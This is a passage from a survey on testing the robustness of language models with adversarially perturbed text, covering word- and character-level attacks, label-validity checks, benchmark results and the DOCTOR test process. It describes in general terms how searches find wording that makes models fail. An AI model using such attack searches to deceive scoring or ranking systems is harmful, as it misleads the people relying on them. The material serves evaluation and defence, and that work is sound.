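One of BERT-Attack's published examples shows how hard it can be to tell whether a label is still correct. The attack changed the premise "Some rooms have balconies" to "Many rooms have balconies". The hypothesis is that all the rooms have balconies.

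The answer depends on how the reader understands "some". In logic, "some" means "at least one", so the premise leaves open whether all the rooms have balconies. In conversation, people usually take "some" to mean "some but not all", because a speaker who knew that every room had a balcony would have said so.

| Reading | "Some rooms have balconies" | "Many rooms have balconies" |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | Neutral | Neutral |
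| Conversational | Contradiction | Contradiction, perhaps less clearly |

The original label was therefore open to dispute even before the attack. The label can still be correct if a reader keeps to one interpretation. But "many" is closer to "all" than "some" is, so a reader who saw a contradiction in the first version could reasonably choose "neutral" for the second, and a model that does the same has not clearly made a mistake.

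The new sentence is grammatical, looks natural and differs from the original by one word, but it may not have a clear correct answer, which is the most important requirement for the test. A tester could show both versions to several people and drop the pair if they disagree about the answer to either. AdvGLUE's rule that four out of five people must agree would provide this check for the altered version.

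### Must an altered text look untouched?

Researchers borrowed the idea of an imperceptible change from work on images, where an attack can alter pixels too slightly for anyone to notice. In text, readers can always see a changed word if they have the original beside it. *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) reviews the resulting disagreement over whether attacks on text need to be imperceptible. One side argues that they do not, since someone evading a filter for offensive language only needs the insult to remain clear. Tonni and colleagues reply that some attackers, such as the writers of fake reviews or phishing emails, do have to convince people.

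They also object to treating suspicion as a yes-or-no matter. They collected 3,715 ratings of film-review sentences on a scale from 1 (confidently human) to 5 (confidently computer-altered). Original sentences averaged 2.05, TextFooler's 2.24, those from an attack that inserts typing errors 2.55, and BAE's 2.68.

The graded ratings showed less suspicion of altered texts than the yes-or-no answers did. Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants suspected 60% of the altered texts and 21% of the originals. In the graded study, only 27% of the ratings for altered texts were 4 or 5, compared with 17% for originals. Tonni and colleagues note that the results agree better if every rating above 1 counts as suspicion, which gives 71% for altered texts. But by that standard, 61% of the ratings for originals also count as suspicion. Raters also often disagreed, and all three gave the same score to only 43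 of 315 sentences.

In a reliability test, a text that looks suspicious can still be valid. Typing errors drew more suspicion than TextFooler's replacements, but AdvGLUE's raters found that typos preserved the answer more often. A tester who rejected suspicious texts could therefore lose many valid ones. Tonni and colleagues also built a version of TextFooler that avoids suspicious wording, and people preferred its sentence in 18 of 23 pairs. This hides the attack better, but a natural sentence can still have the wrong label.

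### How can a tester keep the labels correct?

Stricter thresholds are the easiest remedy. When Hauser and colleagues required a word similarity of at least 0.5, BERT-Attack's success rate fell from 79.4% to 20.7% on AG and from 93.5% to 49.5% on Yelp. But a threshold also rejects some valid changes, and it cannot detect doubtful labels in the original data.

People can check directly whether an altered text keeps its correct answer, provided that the instructions are clear. In Hauser and colleagues' first trial, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning, apparently because both words fitted the sentence, so the researchers had to add an example to explain the question. A tester can avoid this confusion by showing each altered text without its original and asking for its label, as Dyrmishi and colleagues did, with unaltered texts mixed in to measure how often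 people disagree even when nothing has been changed.

A generator limited to one kind of change is easier to check, because a tester can examine each rule once instead of every text the rule produces. Morpheus's inflections and the dialect rules have this advantage. But a search can still select texts where a rule makes a rare mistake, so the tester also needs to check the selected texts.

A language model could do some of this checking, but the evidence is mixed. GPT-4's scores helped Tonni and colleagues predict human suspicion, though its ratings were better for detecting altered texts than for matching people's judgements. Their experiment did not test correct answers. *Truth or Twist?* did so for counterfactuals and found its judge models too unreliable to replace people.

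A fairly accurate judge can still leave many invalid texts in the test. Suppose a search returns 100 texts, of which only 10 are valid, and the judge is right about 90% of the valid texts and 90% of the invalid ones. It accepts 9 valid texts and 9 invalid ones, so half of the accepted texts are invalid.

The tester can correct the overall estimate by having people label a random sample of the same texts. Let $a$ be the share that the judge accepts, $t$ the share of valid texts it accepts and $f$ the share of invalid texts it accepts. The true share of valid texts is then

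$$v = \frac{a-f}{t-f} = \frac{0.18-0.10}{0.90-0.10} = 0.10.$$

This gives the correct total but does not identify which of the 18 accepted texts are valid. A tester who wants to publish them as examples or use them for training still needs people to check each one.

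## What do these tests show about present language models?

Most of the failure rates so far come from models trained for a single task, such as labelling reviews. Many present systems instead use a large language model that follows written instructions. A tester cannot simply run the 2020 attacks on such a model and compare the scores.

### What changes when the target follows instructions?

A fine-tuned classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, usually returns its logits, costs little to run and gives the same answer each time. A chat model writes text, and its answers can vary between runs. Its provider may also charge for every query and hide the logits, which BERT-Attack uses to check whether a replacement has brought the model closer to an error.

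A tester can estimate the missing probability by repeating a question and counting the correct answers, but a precise estimate takes many queries. If the true probability is 0.8, an estimate from 20 answers has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 20}$, or about 9 percentage points. Reducing the error to 2 points takes 400 answers. At that precision, a search step that compares ten candidate words needs 4,000 queries.

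Open-ended answers are also harder to score. If the tester asks for "positive" or "negative" and the model replies "mostly favourable", a script that looks for the exact label will count an error. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluation platform that first flags refusals and off-topic replies, then applies each test's own criteria. A tester should report such replies separately from wrong answers, because a perturbation may change the format of the reply without affecting the model's understanding.

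Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 test typed decision models, which avoid some of these difficulties. These models read an instruction and a text, but return a probability, a score or one of several options instead of prose. TypeSafe introduced the best-known example, Jev, in September 2026. Jev's probabilities can guide a search, and its answers need no interpretation. However, results for Jev may not apply to chat models that reason in text before answering.

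With an instruction-following model, a tester can perturb the instruction as well as the content. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, perturbed only the instruction. In one of their examples, "Evaluate the sentiment of the given text" became "Estimating the emotion of the given text". A damaging change to the instruction can affect the answers to every text in a dataset.

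The attacks searched greedily for damaging versions of six instructions for each of three classification tasks. The average drop in accuracy, as a share of accuracy with the original instruction, was 0.174 with TextFooler, which replaces words, and 0.077 with DeepWordBug, which edits characters. A model with 90% accuracy would fall to about 74% and 83%, respectively. Llama 3 8B's drop was 0.192, compared with 0.059 for Flan-T5 Large, a smaller and older model. The test sets contained between 1,000 and 5,500 texts, but each task had only six instructions, so the results give little indication of how often an ordinary user's wording would cause such a loss.

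When the model corrected the instruction before using it, the drop fell to 0.016 for character edits but only to 0.130 for word replacements. A misspelt word usually shows which word the writer intended, but nothing about "emotion" shows that it replaced "sentiment".

### Did the perturbation cause the error?

If a model's answers vary between runs, it may get an altered text wrong by chance. To separate the two causes, a tester can send the clean text and the altered text several times each. Let $q_0$ and $q_1$ be the observed error rates over $n$ runs of each. The estimated effect is $q_1 - q_0$, with a standard error of about

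$$\sqrt{\frac{q_0(1-q_0) + q_1(1-q_1)}{n}}.$$

If a model errs on 3 of 20 clean runs and 6 of 20 altered runs, its error rate has doubled, but the 15-point difference has a standard error of about 13 points, so chance could easily explain it. With the same error rates over 200 clean and 200 altered runs, the standard error would be about 4 points, and the effect would be clear.

A search makes the problem worse because each variant it tries is another chance for a random error. If a model errs on 1% of runs whatever the wording, a search that tries 100 harmless variants has a 63% chance of producing at least one error. The tester therefore needs to run the selected text again after the search.

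In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked whether random variation could explain Jev's errors on altered questions. After the search for alterations, they sent Jev each clean question and each altered version three times, and counted an alteration as successful only if at least two clean answers were right and at least two altered answers were wrong. Jev answered wrongly in 4 of 2,388 clean runs (0.17%). Character edits changed 24.1% of its correct decisions, synonyms 9.1% and paraphrases 8.0%, so random variation can't account for these results.

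A few questions can have unstable answers without this being visible in the average rerun rate. If a model answers a question wrongly on 30% of runs, it has about a 22% chance of being wrong on at least two of three runs, even without any perturbation.

In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran each unaltered request eight more times and counted it as unstable if any answer was wrong. Across 16 groups of tasks, between 0% and 10% of requests were unstable. The rate was highest for a group of 30 questions about security incidents. The combined attacks seemed to succeed on 26.7% of these questions, but the figure fell to 10.0% after the researchers checked whether the altered texts kept their correct answers. Since 10% of the unaltered requests were also unstable, this group provides no clear evidence that the perturbations did harm.

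### Why does a stored test set miss the worst case?

Some tests search for new perturbed texts that make the model under test fail, while others reuse texts perturbed earlier, usually in attacks on other models. AdvGLUE's human-checked texts, for example, come from attacks on models based on BERT and RoBERTa. AdvGLUE++, from 2023, adds texts from attacks such as TextFooler and TextBugger. PromptRobust perturbs prompts instead, with changes that range from single characters to whole sentences.

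Stored sets take little compute to run and test every model on the same questions. The aiXamine platform includes 576 AdvGLUE texts and 38,054 from AdvGLUE++, and Deniz and colleagues had used it to assess more than 50 models by April 2025. The platform scores models on these sets by accuracy, which reflects both robustness and general ability. A model that falls from 95% on clean texts to 80% on altered ones therefore gets the same score as a model that falls from 82% to 80%. Scores on the smaller set are also imprecise. At 80% accuracy, the standard error on 576 texts is 1.7 percentage points, so a two-point difference between models is weak evidence that one is better.

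A score on a stored set, like the result of an incomplete search, is only an upper bound on the true worst-case score because the set contains only a few of the possible candidates, so a high score does not show worst-case robustness. The stored variants may also reflect the weaknesses of a model other than the one being tested, as with Morpheus and BERT-Attack. Lan and colleagues used Jev to guide eight text attacks, then gave the same altered texts to five other decision models. Among texts that had passed the label checks, those from Charmer, a thorough search over character edits, succeeded against Jev in 93.1% of cases and against the other models in 12.9–28.2%. The other models may be more robust, or the search may have adapted to Jev.

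The results also depend on how extensively the attacker searches for successful alterations. Hu and colleagues compared the first altered text a language model proposed with the result of a full search, on 465 pairs of a question and an attack method. The first proposal changed 13.1% of Jev's correct decisions, and the full search changed 43.2%. Both figures include inserted arguments and commands, which are not perturbations of wording. For character edits, synonyms and paraphrases together, single proposals succeeded in only 0.8% of the sampled cases, while the full search succeeded in 13.4% of all eligible cases. A small set of rewordings chosen without a search would have suggested that rewording almost never changes Jev's correct decisions.

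Stronger searches can require many more queries, however. In the tests by Lan and colleagues, Charmer used an average of 5,756 queries per text, or about 2.8 million for the 488 texts in the comparison, while DeepWordBug used 115 per text. A tester who pays for each query may be able to afford only a weaker search such as DeepWordBug.

### Can a model have seen the test?

Public test sets can enter a model's training data, either because a developer includes them or because a program collects them from the web. Agrawal and colleagues, for example, openly used AdvGLUE and PromptBench, a collection from the same research group as PromptRobust, to build a training set of 2,900 pairs of clean and altered texts. They trained a model on these pairs to repair instructions, which reduced the average performance drop by 59.2%. This is a legitimate defence, but AdvGLUE is no longer an independent test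 of a model trained on those pairs.

The six test instructions for each task also came from PromptBench. A reader would need to know how closely the training and test material overlap before treating the 59.2% as evidence of general robustness.

Outside testers cannot inspect the training data of many commercial models, but they can check for signs of memorisation by applying the same attack to new source texts and comparing the results with the stored set. Suppose a model scores 95% on the clean versions of both sets, 92% on the stored perturbations and 78% on the new ones. The model may have memorised answers to the stored set, but the new perturbations may also be stronger. To help distinguish these explanations, testers should also give both sets to a model whose training data are known.

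### How many apparent failures survive a label check?

Checking the labels changes the results on decision models more than any other correction. Lan and colleagues produced 10,093 altered candidates from 1,332 samples, including film reviews, multiple-choice questions and requests to select a software tool. GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash then answered each altered candidate without seeing the original answer. After this check, an attack counted only if both models gave the original answer.

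The table shows the share of correctly answered samples for which at least one candidate caused an error.

| Model | Before the check (%) | After the check (%) | Share of successes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 69.7 | 36.6 | 47% |
| KEV | 49.1 | 20.0 | 59% |
| AutoTrust | 48.8 | 12.5 | 74% |
| OpenJEV | 45.4 | 12.8 | 72% |
| Bosun | 38.9 | 22.5 | 42% |
| Liquid D1 | 51.9 | 19.5 | 62% |

The check also changes the ranking. Bosun seems the most robust of the six before the check but has the second-highest failure rate after it.

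The lower figures are safer estimates, but they are not exact failure rates. The check removes a real failure if a valid typo also confuses one of the two checking models. These models may also be unable to answer some of the clean questions. On questions about whether a market price would rise or fall, the check lowered the attack success rate against Jev from 85.9% to 19.7%. Some of that drop may reflect the difficulty of forecasting prices rather than changes in the altered texts.

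The effect of the check differs greatly between attacks. The next table shows the success rates against Jev on MMLU and SST-2, a set of film-review sentences. The query counts are averages over these two datasets and two others.

| Attack | What it changes | Queries per text | SST-2, before / after check (%) | MMLU, before / after check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Characters | 115 | 22.4 / 18.4 | 52.9 / 11.8 |
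| Charmer | Characters | 5,756 | 94.9 / 59.2 | 95.1 / 28.4 |
| TextFooler | Words | 329 | 30.6 / 12.2 | 83.8 / 6.9 |
| SememePSO | Words | 2,027 | 64.3 / 13.3 | 92.2 / 19.1 |
| SCPN | Sentence structure | 11 | 12.2 / 1.0 | 25.5 / 2.0 |

On MMLU, the check removed more than 90% of TextFooler's apparent successes. Replacing a word in an exam question can easily change which fact it tests. Words in film reviews can be replaced more freely, but even on those reviews, fewer than half of TextFooler's successes remained.

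Hu and colleagues also used language models to check the answers, and kept 73% of the character edits, 69% of the synonym substitutions and 93% of the paraphrases. Their reference answers also need some caution, because for 586 of the 862 questions the reference was Jev's own stable answer. The results for these questions mainly measure whether Jev keeps its answer, which is close to CheckList's invariance test. Three other language-model agents agreed with nearly all of these reference answers, but any errors that the models share would remain.

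### How did the newest models do?

Lan and colleagues also made a smaller stored set of 141 perturbations from 120 samples. They favoured texts that had fooled several of the six models used for selection, and people made the final decision on every text. In October 2026 they ran the set on 30 models, 24 of which were not used for selection.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Altered accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
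| OpenAI Decisions | 91.4 | 77.9 |
| Perplexity PPLX-Decider-27B | 94.3 | 75.9 |
| KEV-27B | 92.9 | 69.5 |
| Jev | 97.9 | 27.0 |
| GLiNER2.5-340M | 49.6 | 46.8 |

OpenAI Decisions, a service in OpenAI's API, lost 13.5 points on 140 usable pairs, a net loss of about 19 correct answers. It had the highest accuracy on the altered texts, but nobody searched for texts that would lower its accuracy in particular. Jev's score is much lower partly because Jev guided the original search, so the table does not rank the two fairly. GLiNER2.5-340M lost the least of the five, but it was wrong on half the clean texts and so had few correct answers to lose.

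Texts chosen for their effect on other models still cause errors in OpenAI Decisions, a recent commercial system. This result doesn't measure the system's average performance on users' texts or its worst-case performance.

### Do newer designs resist better?

Developers often compress language models to make them cheaper to run. In *Decomposed Trust*, Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) tested one compression method, which replaces large tables of parameters with products of smaller ones. They measured how much less accurate models were on AdvGLUE++ than on clean texts in sentiment analysis, inference and the detection of duplicate questions. Compressed versions of LLaMA-2 13B often lost less accuracy than the original, but the results were mixed.

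A smaller fall in accuracy does not necessarily make a compressed model the better choice. In an invented example, accuracy falls from 90% to 65% for the original model and from 75% to 60% for the compressed one. The compressed model loses ten points less but still gives more wrong answers on the altered texts. A report therefore needs to give accuracy before and after the texts are altered, as well as the difference.

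The same study found that the 13-billion-parameter models generally lost more accuracy than the 7-billion ones, and that chat versions generally lost more than base versions. Asante and colleagues attribute the second result to the chat models' tendency to follow instructions. That would explain errors caused by hidden commands better than errors caused by the misspellings and synonyms in AdvGLUE++. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, so these results describe an older generation of models.

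Another newer design, the latent-reasoning model, performed much worse. It carries out its intermediate steps as vectors instead of words, which saves time. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, placed five tokens in front of school mathematics problems and used gradients to choose the most damaging ones. On GSM8K, a standard set of such problems, the accuracy of CODI, a latent-reasoning model, fell from 56.00% to 3.89%. Llama-3.2-1B, the model CODI is based on, fell from 40.67% to 25.33% when it wrote out its reasoning.

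The comparison is informative because the two systems share a base model. But both systems are small, the tests used only 100–300 problems per dataset, and the attack needs access to the model's parameters. The chosen tokens also do not reflect how people write.

Chen and colleagues also ran a black-box test in which they put irrelevant sentences containing numbers before each problem. They describe it as a measure of average robustness, but a model gets credit for a problem only if it answers correctly after every sentence in the pool, which makes it a worst-case test over a stored set in the terms used here.

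Worst-case failures are also common in models that score texts, such as those that rank search results. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, edited irrelevant search results and poor chatbot answers to make models score them above better ones. Their search tried 256 candidates at each of up to 512 steps, or up to 131,072 in all. Replacements from a masked language model succeeded in 93.8–100% of cases, depending on the type of scoring model.

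Those rates measure vulnerability to a very persistent search. Tamber and colleagues warn that a smaller search budget can make models look more robust than they are, so they also count the steps needed for success. For a model that scores chatbot answers, training on several kinds of attack raised the average number of steps from 49 to 83 but lowered the success rate only from 99.3% to 97.0%. An irrelevant passage might also have become relevant after dozens of replacements, and their definition of success does not exclude such cases.

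### What has improved since 2020?

Ordinary typing errors now seem to do little harm to the strongest models. Romanou and colleagues found a loss of about 2% for Claude Opus 4.5, though this can't be compared directly with older results because no common test links them. Typos chosen to do the most harm remain a serious weakness in some recent systems. Charmer changed Jev's answer on 59.2% of the film-review sentences even after the label check, compared with 18.4% for DeepWordBug, which needs less computation.

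For word substitutions, the apparent improvement depends on how carefully the tester checks meaning. TextFooler succeeded on 86.6% of film-review sentences against BERT in 2020 and on 30.6% against Jev in 2026. The 2020 rate was 10.6% under the stricter rules of Morris and colleagues, and the rate for Jev is 12.2% after the label check. The datasets and checks differ, so these figures can't show a trend. But they suggest that much of the fall from 86.6% to 30.6% may involve invalid texts, on which a better model has more reason to change its answer.

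The evidence on grammar and dialect is weaker. Neither decision-model benchmark includes a generator restricted to inflection or dialect, so the benchmarks' scores can't show whether the weakness Morpheus found remains. Paraphrases are a poor substitute for inflection or dialect changes because they normally keep standard grammar. Marcuzzi and colleagues' work on learners' errors shows that grammatical errors still affected language models in 2026, but it measures social bias and uses no search.

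Edits that change the meaning need a different test, because the model should change its answer. Hu and colleagues added wrong options that differed from the correct one by a single detail. These misled Jev in 8.3% of cases and eight open decision models in 17.3–83.9%. The two models with the worst results choose an answer by comparing vectors, which may be nearly the same for two options that differ by one word. Many of the added options were in fact correct, so without the validity review Jev's rate would have been 38.4%.

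Lan and colleagues included 60 questions from NevIR, where a negation decides which passage is relevant. Jev chose correctly on 49 of them before any attack. An invariance test would leave out the other 11, on which Jev had already missed the difference in meaning.

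## How do the generators fit together in a reliability test suite?

No single generator can show that a system is reliable, because each one tests only some of the ways users' language varies. Tan and colleagues (2021) proposed a process for deciding which tests a system needs. They use the engineering term "reliability", which means performing a specified function under specified conditions, because testers then have to say which communities the system must work for. They think the more common term "robustness" encourages researchers to treat unfamiliar kinds of English as noise.

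### The six steps of DOCTOR

The process is called DOCTOR after the initials of its steps.

1. Define the requirements. Experts and representatives of the affected people choose the dimensions, the performance measure and the pass mark for each dimension.
2. Operationalise the dimensions. NLP practitioners turn each dimension into a distribution of altered texts that a program can sample from.
3. Construct the tests. Testers choose a generator for each dimension and decide whether to average over its output or search it for failures.
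4. Test the system and report the results. The report uses the same measure for held-out, average-case and worst-case performance.
5. Observe the deployed system. The people it affects report problems through a panel or, if the developer is small, through an online form.
6. Refine the requirements and tests. Testers add dimensions that they missed and revise priorities and thresholds.

Tan and colleagues suggest publishing the scores in the system's model card, a short document about its performance and intended use. Testers can also store the altered texts so that an auditor can check whether the tests worked as planned.

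### Who sets the requirements, and who sees the tests?

Experts from several fields contribute dimensions to test. Linguists know how spelling and grammar vary, and subject specialists know the quirks of a task, such as an essay scorer's tendency to reward length. Ethicists and social scientists advise on attributes such as gender and disability. Nobody can test every dimension, so representatives of the affected people help decide which matter most. Tan and colleagues regard this as a question of values and power as well as expertise. Ethicists then set the worst-case thresholds in consultation with the others. Few development teams can assemble such a group for every product, so Tan and colleagues accept that practitioners with ethics training may have to do this work within a team.

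The paper proposes separate tests at three levels. Developers test often to find and repair weaknesses. A specialist team elsewhere in the company tests before major releases and after incidents. A regulator sets minimum standards and tests systems for certification.

The regulator's tests should need only black-box access, partly because companies may refuse to share their code. The regulator should also keep the test texts and the generator's settings hidden, so that developers cannot tune a system to pass, but it could publish the standard's dimensions, measures and thresholds.

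Black-box access can still be too limited for some tests. For example, BERT-Attack needs logits, but a commercial scoring system may return only a mark. Tan and colleagues suggest the field could agree on a standard set of outputs that every system must provide to testers.

### What does each generator contribute?

The table compares the generators in their usual forms.

| | Random rules | Morpheus | BERT-Attack | Polyjuice |
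|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the target model | Final answers | Logits, or a task score that changes gradually | Logits | None to generate texts; final answers to score them |
| Language resources | Word lists, keyboard layouts or grammar rules | Inflection tool and part-of-speech tagger | Masked language model, stop-word list and, for sentiment, antonym list | Fine-tuned GPT-2 and the sentence pairs used to train it |
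| Assumption about the correct answer | Unchanged, or changes in a known direction | Unchanged | Unchanged | None |
| Dimension covered | One per rule | Inflection | Word choice, often mixed with other changes | Eight kinds of edit, including negation and quantity |
| Human labour | Write rules and measure how often errors occur | Check the selected texts | Check the selected texts, many of which may be invalid | Label every text |
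| Question the score answers | How well does the system usually handle this change? | How much harm can word endings do? | Can replacement words make the system fail? | Does the system give the right answer after a small edit? |

A regulator comparing ten systems can test them all on one labelled set of Polyjuice sentences. With Morpheus or BERT-Attack, people have to check ten sets of texts, because the perturbations are generated separately for each system.

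### A suite for student answers in Singapore

Tan and colleagues illustrate the process by imagining that Singapore's education ministry is writing requirements for automated scoring systems. Schools teach most subjects in English, but many students speak another language at home. Singapore has a prestige and a colloquial variety of English, and fluency in the prestige variety is linked to social and economic status. An automated scorer for history that penalises grammatical errors could therefore keep poorer students out of the courses they want, and penalising spelling errors could do the same to dyslexic students.

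The relevant experts are teachers, linguists and computer scientists. Student unions can represent university students, and focus groups can represent younger ones.

Suppose a student writes, "Singapore was captured by the Japanese in 1942." The table lists a generator for each dimension and shows how two scorers should respond, one grading historical content and the other grammar. The choices of generator and the examples are illustrative.

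| Dimension | Generator | Altered answer | History mark | Grammar mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | Random typing rules | Singapore was captrued by the Japanese in 1942 | Same | Same |
| Word endings | Morpheus | Singapore were capture by the Japanese in 1942 | Same | May fall |
| Colloquial grammar | Dialect rules | Singapore give the Japanese capture in 1942 | Same | May fall |
| Vocabulary | BERT-Attack, restricted | Singapore was taken by the Japanese in 1942 | Same | Same |
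| Historical claim | Polyjuice | Singapore was not captured by the Japanese in 1942 | Should fall | Same |

The grammar mark depends on which variety of English students are expected to use in the examination. If students may answer in Colloquial Singapore English, the third answer should not lose marks. For the grammar scorer, the ministry can replace the invariance assumption with a weaker rule that an added grammatical error must never raise the mark. Teachers would still have to decide how far the mark should fall.

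Several generators need restrictions before the ministry can use them on history answers. Morpheus could change "Singapore was a British colony" to "Singapore is a British colony", which makes a different historical claim, so teachers would need to exclude such changes. BERT-Attack might replace "captured" with "attacked", so the ministry should limit it to replacements that teachers have approved. The typing rules should not alter key terms, because Tan and colleagues expect invariance only for misspellings of other words.

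A history scorer should also give answers with the same content the same score, whatever their length. Ji and colleagues describe a generator, NLPLego, that could help test this. It strips a sentence down to its basic structure, then puts the optional phrases back one at a time, sometimes with different wording. In one of their examples, it removes "On May 3" from a sentence about a fire. That phrase is grammatically optional, but a date may earn a mark in a history exam, so teachers would have to identify the phrases that carry no marks.

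Students may also try to trick the scorer into giving a weak answer a high mark. To test for this, the ministry could start from wrong answers and have BERT-Attack search for word replacements that raise the mark. This reverses the attack's usual goal. Teachers would have to confirm that the altered answers are still wrong.

For the average-case tests, the ministry could count how often each change occurs in a sample of real scripts, with separate counts for students who speak English at home and those who don't.

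### Does the scorer pass?

Suppose the ministry tests a history scorer on 500 answers that teachers have marked, and counts the scorer's mark as correct if it is within one point of the teacher's. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Test | Share of correct marks |
|---|---|
| Held-out answers, unaltered | 0.90 |
| Average case, word endings at the rates found in students' scripts | 0.86 |
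| Worst case, word endings chosen by Morpheus | 0.62 |

The relative gap between the average and worst cases is

$$\delta = \frac{0.86 - 0.62}{0.86} \approx 28\%.$$

If the ministry allows a gap of at most 20%, the scorer fails. With the same average of 0.86, it would need a worst-case score of at least 0.8 × 0.86, or 0.688, to pass.

If the ministry sets a threshold only on the gap, a scorer can pass despite being less accurate on ordinary variation. For example, a scorer with an average of 0.75 and the same worst case of 0.62 would pass because its gap is only 17%. The ministry should therefore also set a minimum average-case score.

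The verdict also depends on the validity checks. At a worst-case score of 0.62, the scorer gives 190 wrong marks. If 50 of those answers were marked wrongly before any alteration, the search found 140 new failures. Suppose teachers decide that 34 of these are invalid because the altered answer deserves a different mark, and searching those 34 answers again finds no valid failure. The worst-case score then rises to 0.688 and the scorer just passes. Teachers therefore need to check the failures before the ministry announces a result.

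If the scorer passes and schools begin to use it, the ministry can regularly compare its marks with teachers' marks on a sample of scripts. Appeals might show, for example, that the scorer handles answers that contain Malay words badly. The ministry would then add language mixing as a dimension and test the scorer again.

### A ready-made suite

DOCTOR leaves the choice of dimensions to the people involved. In *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) offer a more standardised framework and a toolkit called RobTest. They object that researchers often judge a model's robustness by a single attack, although a model that handles inflections well may still fail on typos.

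RobTest covers eight dimensions:

- typos;
- characters replaced by others that look similar;
- misspellings that sound like the original word;
- synonyms;
- replacements from a masked language model, as in BERT-Attack;
- inflections, as in Morpheus;
- changes of sentence structure;
- irrelevant text added at the end.

RobTest labels each kind of change by whether ordinary users, malicious users or both are likely to produce it. For each kind, it reports average-case and worst-case scores at several levels of alteration.

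The table shows the accuracy of a RoBERTa model on film-review sentences with typos of the kind a malicious user might add. Its accuracy on unaltered sentences was 95.3%. One version of the test chooses what to alter without using the model. The other hides each word in turn, measures the effect on the model's confidence and alters the most influential words.

| Test | 5% of characters altered | 10% | 30% |
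|---|---|---|---|
| Without model scores, average | 90.1 | 84.5 | 65.5 |
| Without model scores, worst case | 35.5 | 13.5 | 0.4 |
| With model scores, average | 71.7 | 60.0 | 53.9 |
| With model scores, worst case | 66.3 | 45.0 | 18.8 |

Using the model's scores lowered the average but made the worst case less severe. Chen and colleagues suggest that this test explored fewer possibilities because it altered only certain words. A tester with more access to a model may therefore miss worse failures that a tester with less access would find.

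The relative gap for the test without model scores is 61% even when only 5% of characters change. RobTest generates at least 100 versions of each sentence at each level, which gives the model many chances to fail. A regulator that sets a 20% threshold therefore also has to specify how many versions to generate and how much to alter them.

To combine the levels into one score, RobTest gives less weight to heavily altered texts because they are more likely to be invalid. Let $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n$ be the scores from the heaviest level of alteration to the lightest, and start with $V_1 = \theta_1$. The toolkit then calculates

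$$V_t = \beta V_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\theta_t .$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, the lightest level supplies half of the final score and the next lightest a quarter. Under this formula, a smaller $\beta$ puts more weight on the lightest level, so a tester who wants to emphasize heavy alterations needs a larger $\beta$. The paper recommends the opposite, a smaller $\beta$ to emphasize heavy alterations in high-stakes uses.

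The weighting works only if light alterations are usually valid. Three people judged samples of 50 successful altered texts for each method and level. A text counted as valid if it kept the original label and the meaning that determined that label.

| Change | Valid at 5% (%) | Valid at 10% (%) | Valid at 30% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflections | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Typos, ordinary users | 100 | 100 | 100 |
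| Typos, malicious users | 96 | 94 | 26 |
| Masked-model replacements | 46 | 44 | 32 |
| Synonyms | 44 | 32 | 20 |
| Sentence structure | not reported | 28 | 6 |

The percentages in the headings measure the share of characters altered for malicious typos, the distance between sentence embeddings for sentence structure, and the share of words altered for the other four kinds of change. For malicious typos, the weighting reduces the influence of the many invalid texts at 30%. It can't correct the scores for synonyms or masked-model replacements, because more than half of the successful texts of those kinds are invalid even at the lightest level.

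The same problem weakens one of the paper's conclusions. Chen and colleagues advise developers to improve how the RoBERTa model handles varied sentence structures because it often failed on them. But only 28% of the successful structural changes in the 10% sample were valid, so many of those failures may be mistakes in the test. Their suggestion to use human validity ratings as weights in future work would address this problem more directly.

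RobTest would save the Singapore ministry programming work, but its dimensions are meant to apply to any task, and Chen and colleagues leave task-specific ones to later work. The ministry would therefore still have to decide which changes should affect a grammar mark.

### Testing without known answers

Teachers may have time to mark only a few hundred answers, while the ministry has thousands of unmarked ones. Software engineers handle such cases with metamorphic testing, which checks whether a program's outputs for related inputs agree.

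*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, its answer is hard to check. But if every connection works in both directions, swapping the start and the destination should leave the distance unchanged. If the program gives two different distances, at least one is wrong.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define a metamorphic relation as a rule of the form

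$$\mathcal{R}_i(x_1, x_2) \Rightarrow \mathcal{R}_o(f(x_1), f(x_2)).$$

If the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ satisfy the relation $\mathcal{R}_i$, the system $f$'s outputs should satisfy the relation $\mathcal{R}_o$. For a history scorer, $\mathcal{R}_i$ could be "the answers differ only in harmless word endings" and $\mathcal{R}_o$ "the marks are equal". For a grammar scorer, $\mathcal{R}_i$ could be "the second answer has an extra grammatical error" and $\mathcal{R}_o$ "the second mark is no higher". CheckList's invariance and directional tests come from this tradition, as *Beyond Accuracy* acknowledges.

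Cho and colleagues collected 191 such relations for language tasks from the research literature. They implemented 36 and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. In one case, GPT-4 classified a sentence as neither following from another nor contradicting it, but classified it as following when the input was paraphrased. Detecting this inconsistency did not require knowing which classification was correct.

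On average, 18% of the tests reported a failure. Tests with labelled answers found more faults, but the metamorphic tests found 11% of the failures that labelled tests had missed. Some reported failures were not real, because an automatic change can alter the meaning of a text, and this still happened when a language model made the changes.

Passing is weak evidence too, because a system without violations may still contain faults, as *Towards a Complete Metamorphic Testing Pipeline* (2023) points out. A scorer that gave every answer five out of ten would satisfy both relations suggested for Singapore. A scorer could also undervalue every answer by a particular group of students and still be consistent. The ministry can use metamorphic tests to search many unmarked scripts for inconsistencies, but it needs the teachers' marks to measure accuracy.

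### What can a passing score miss?

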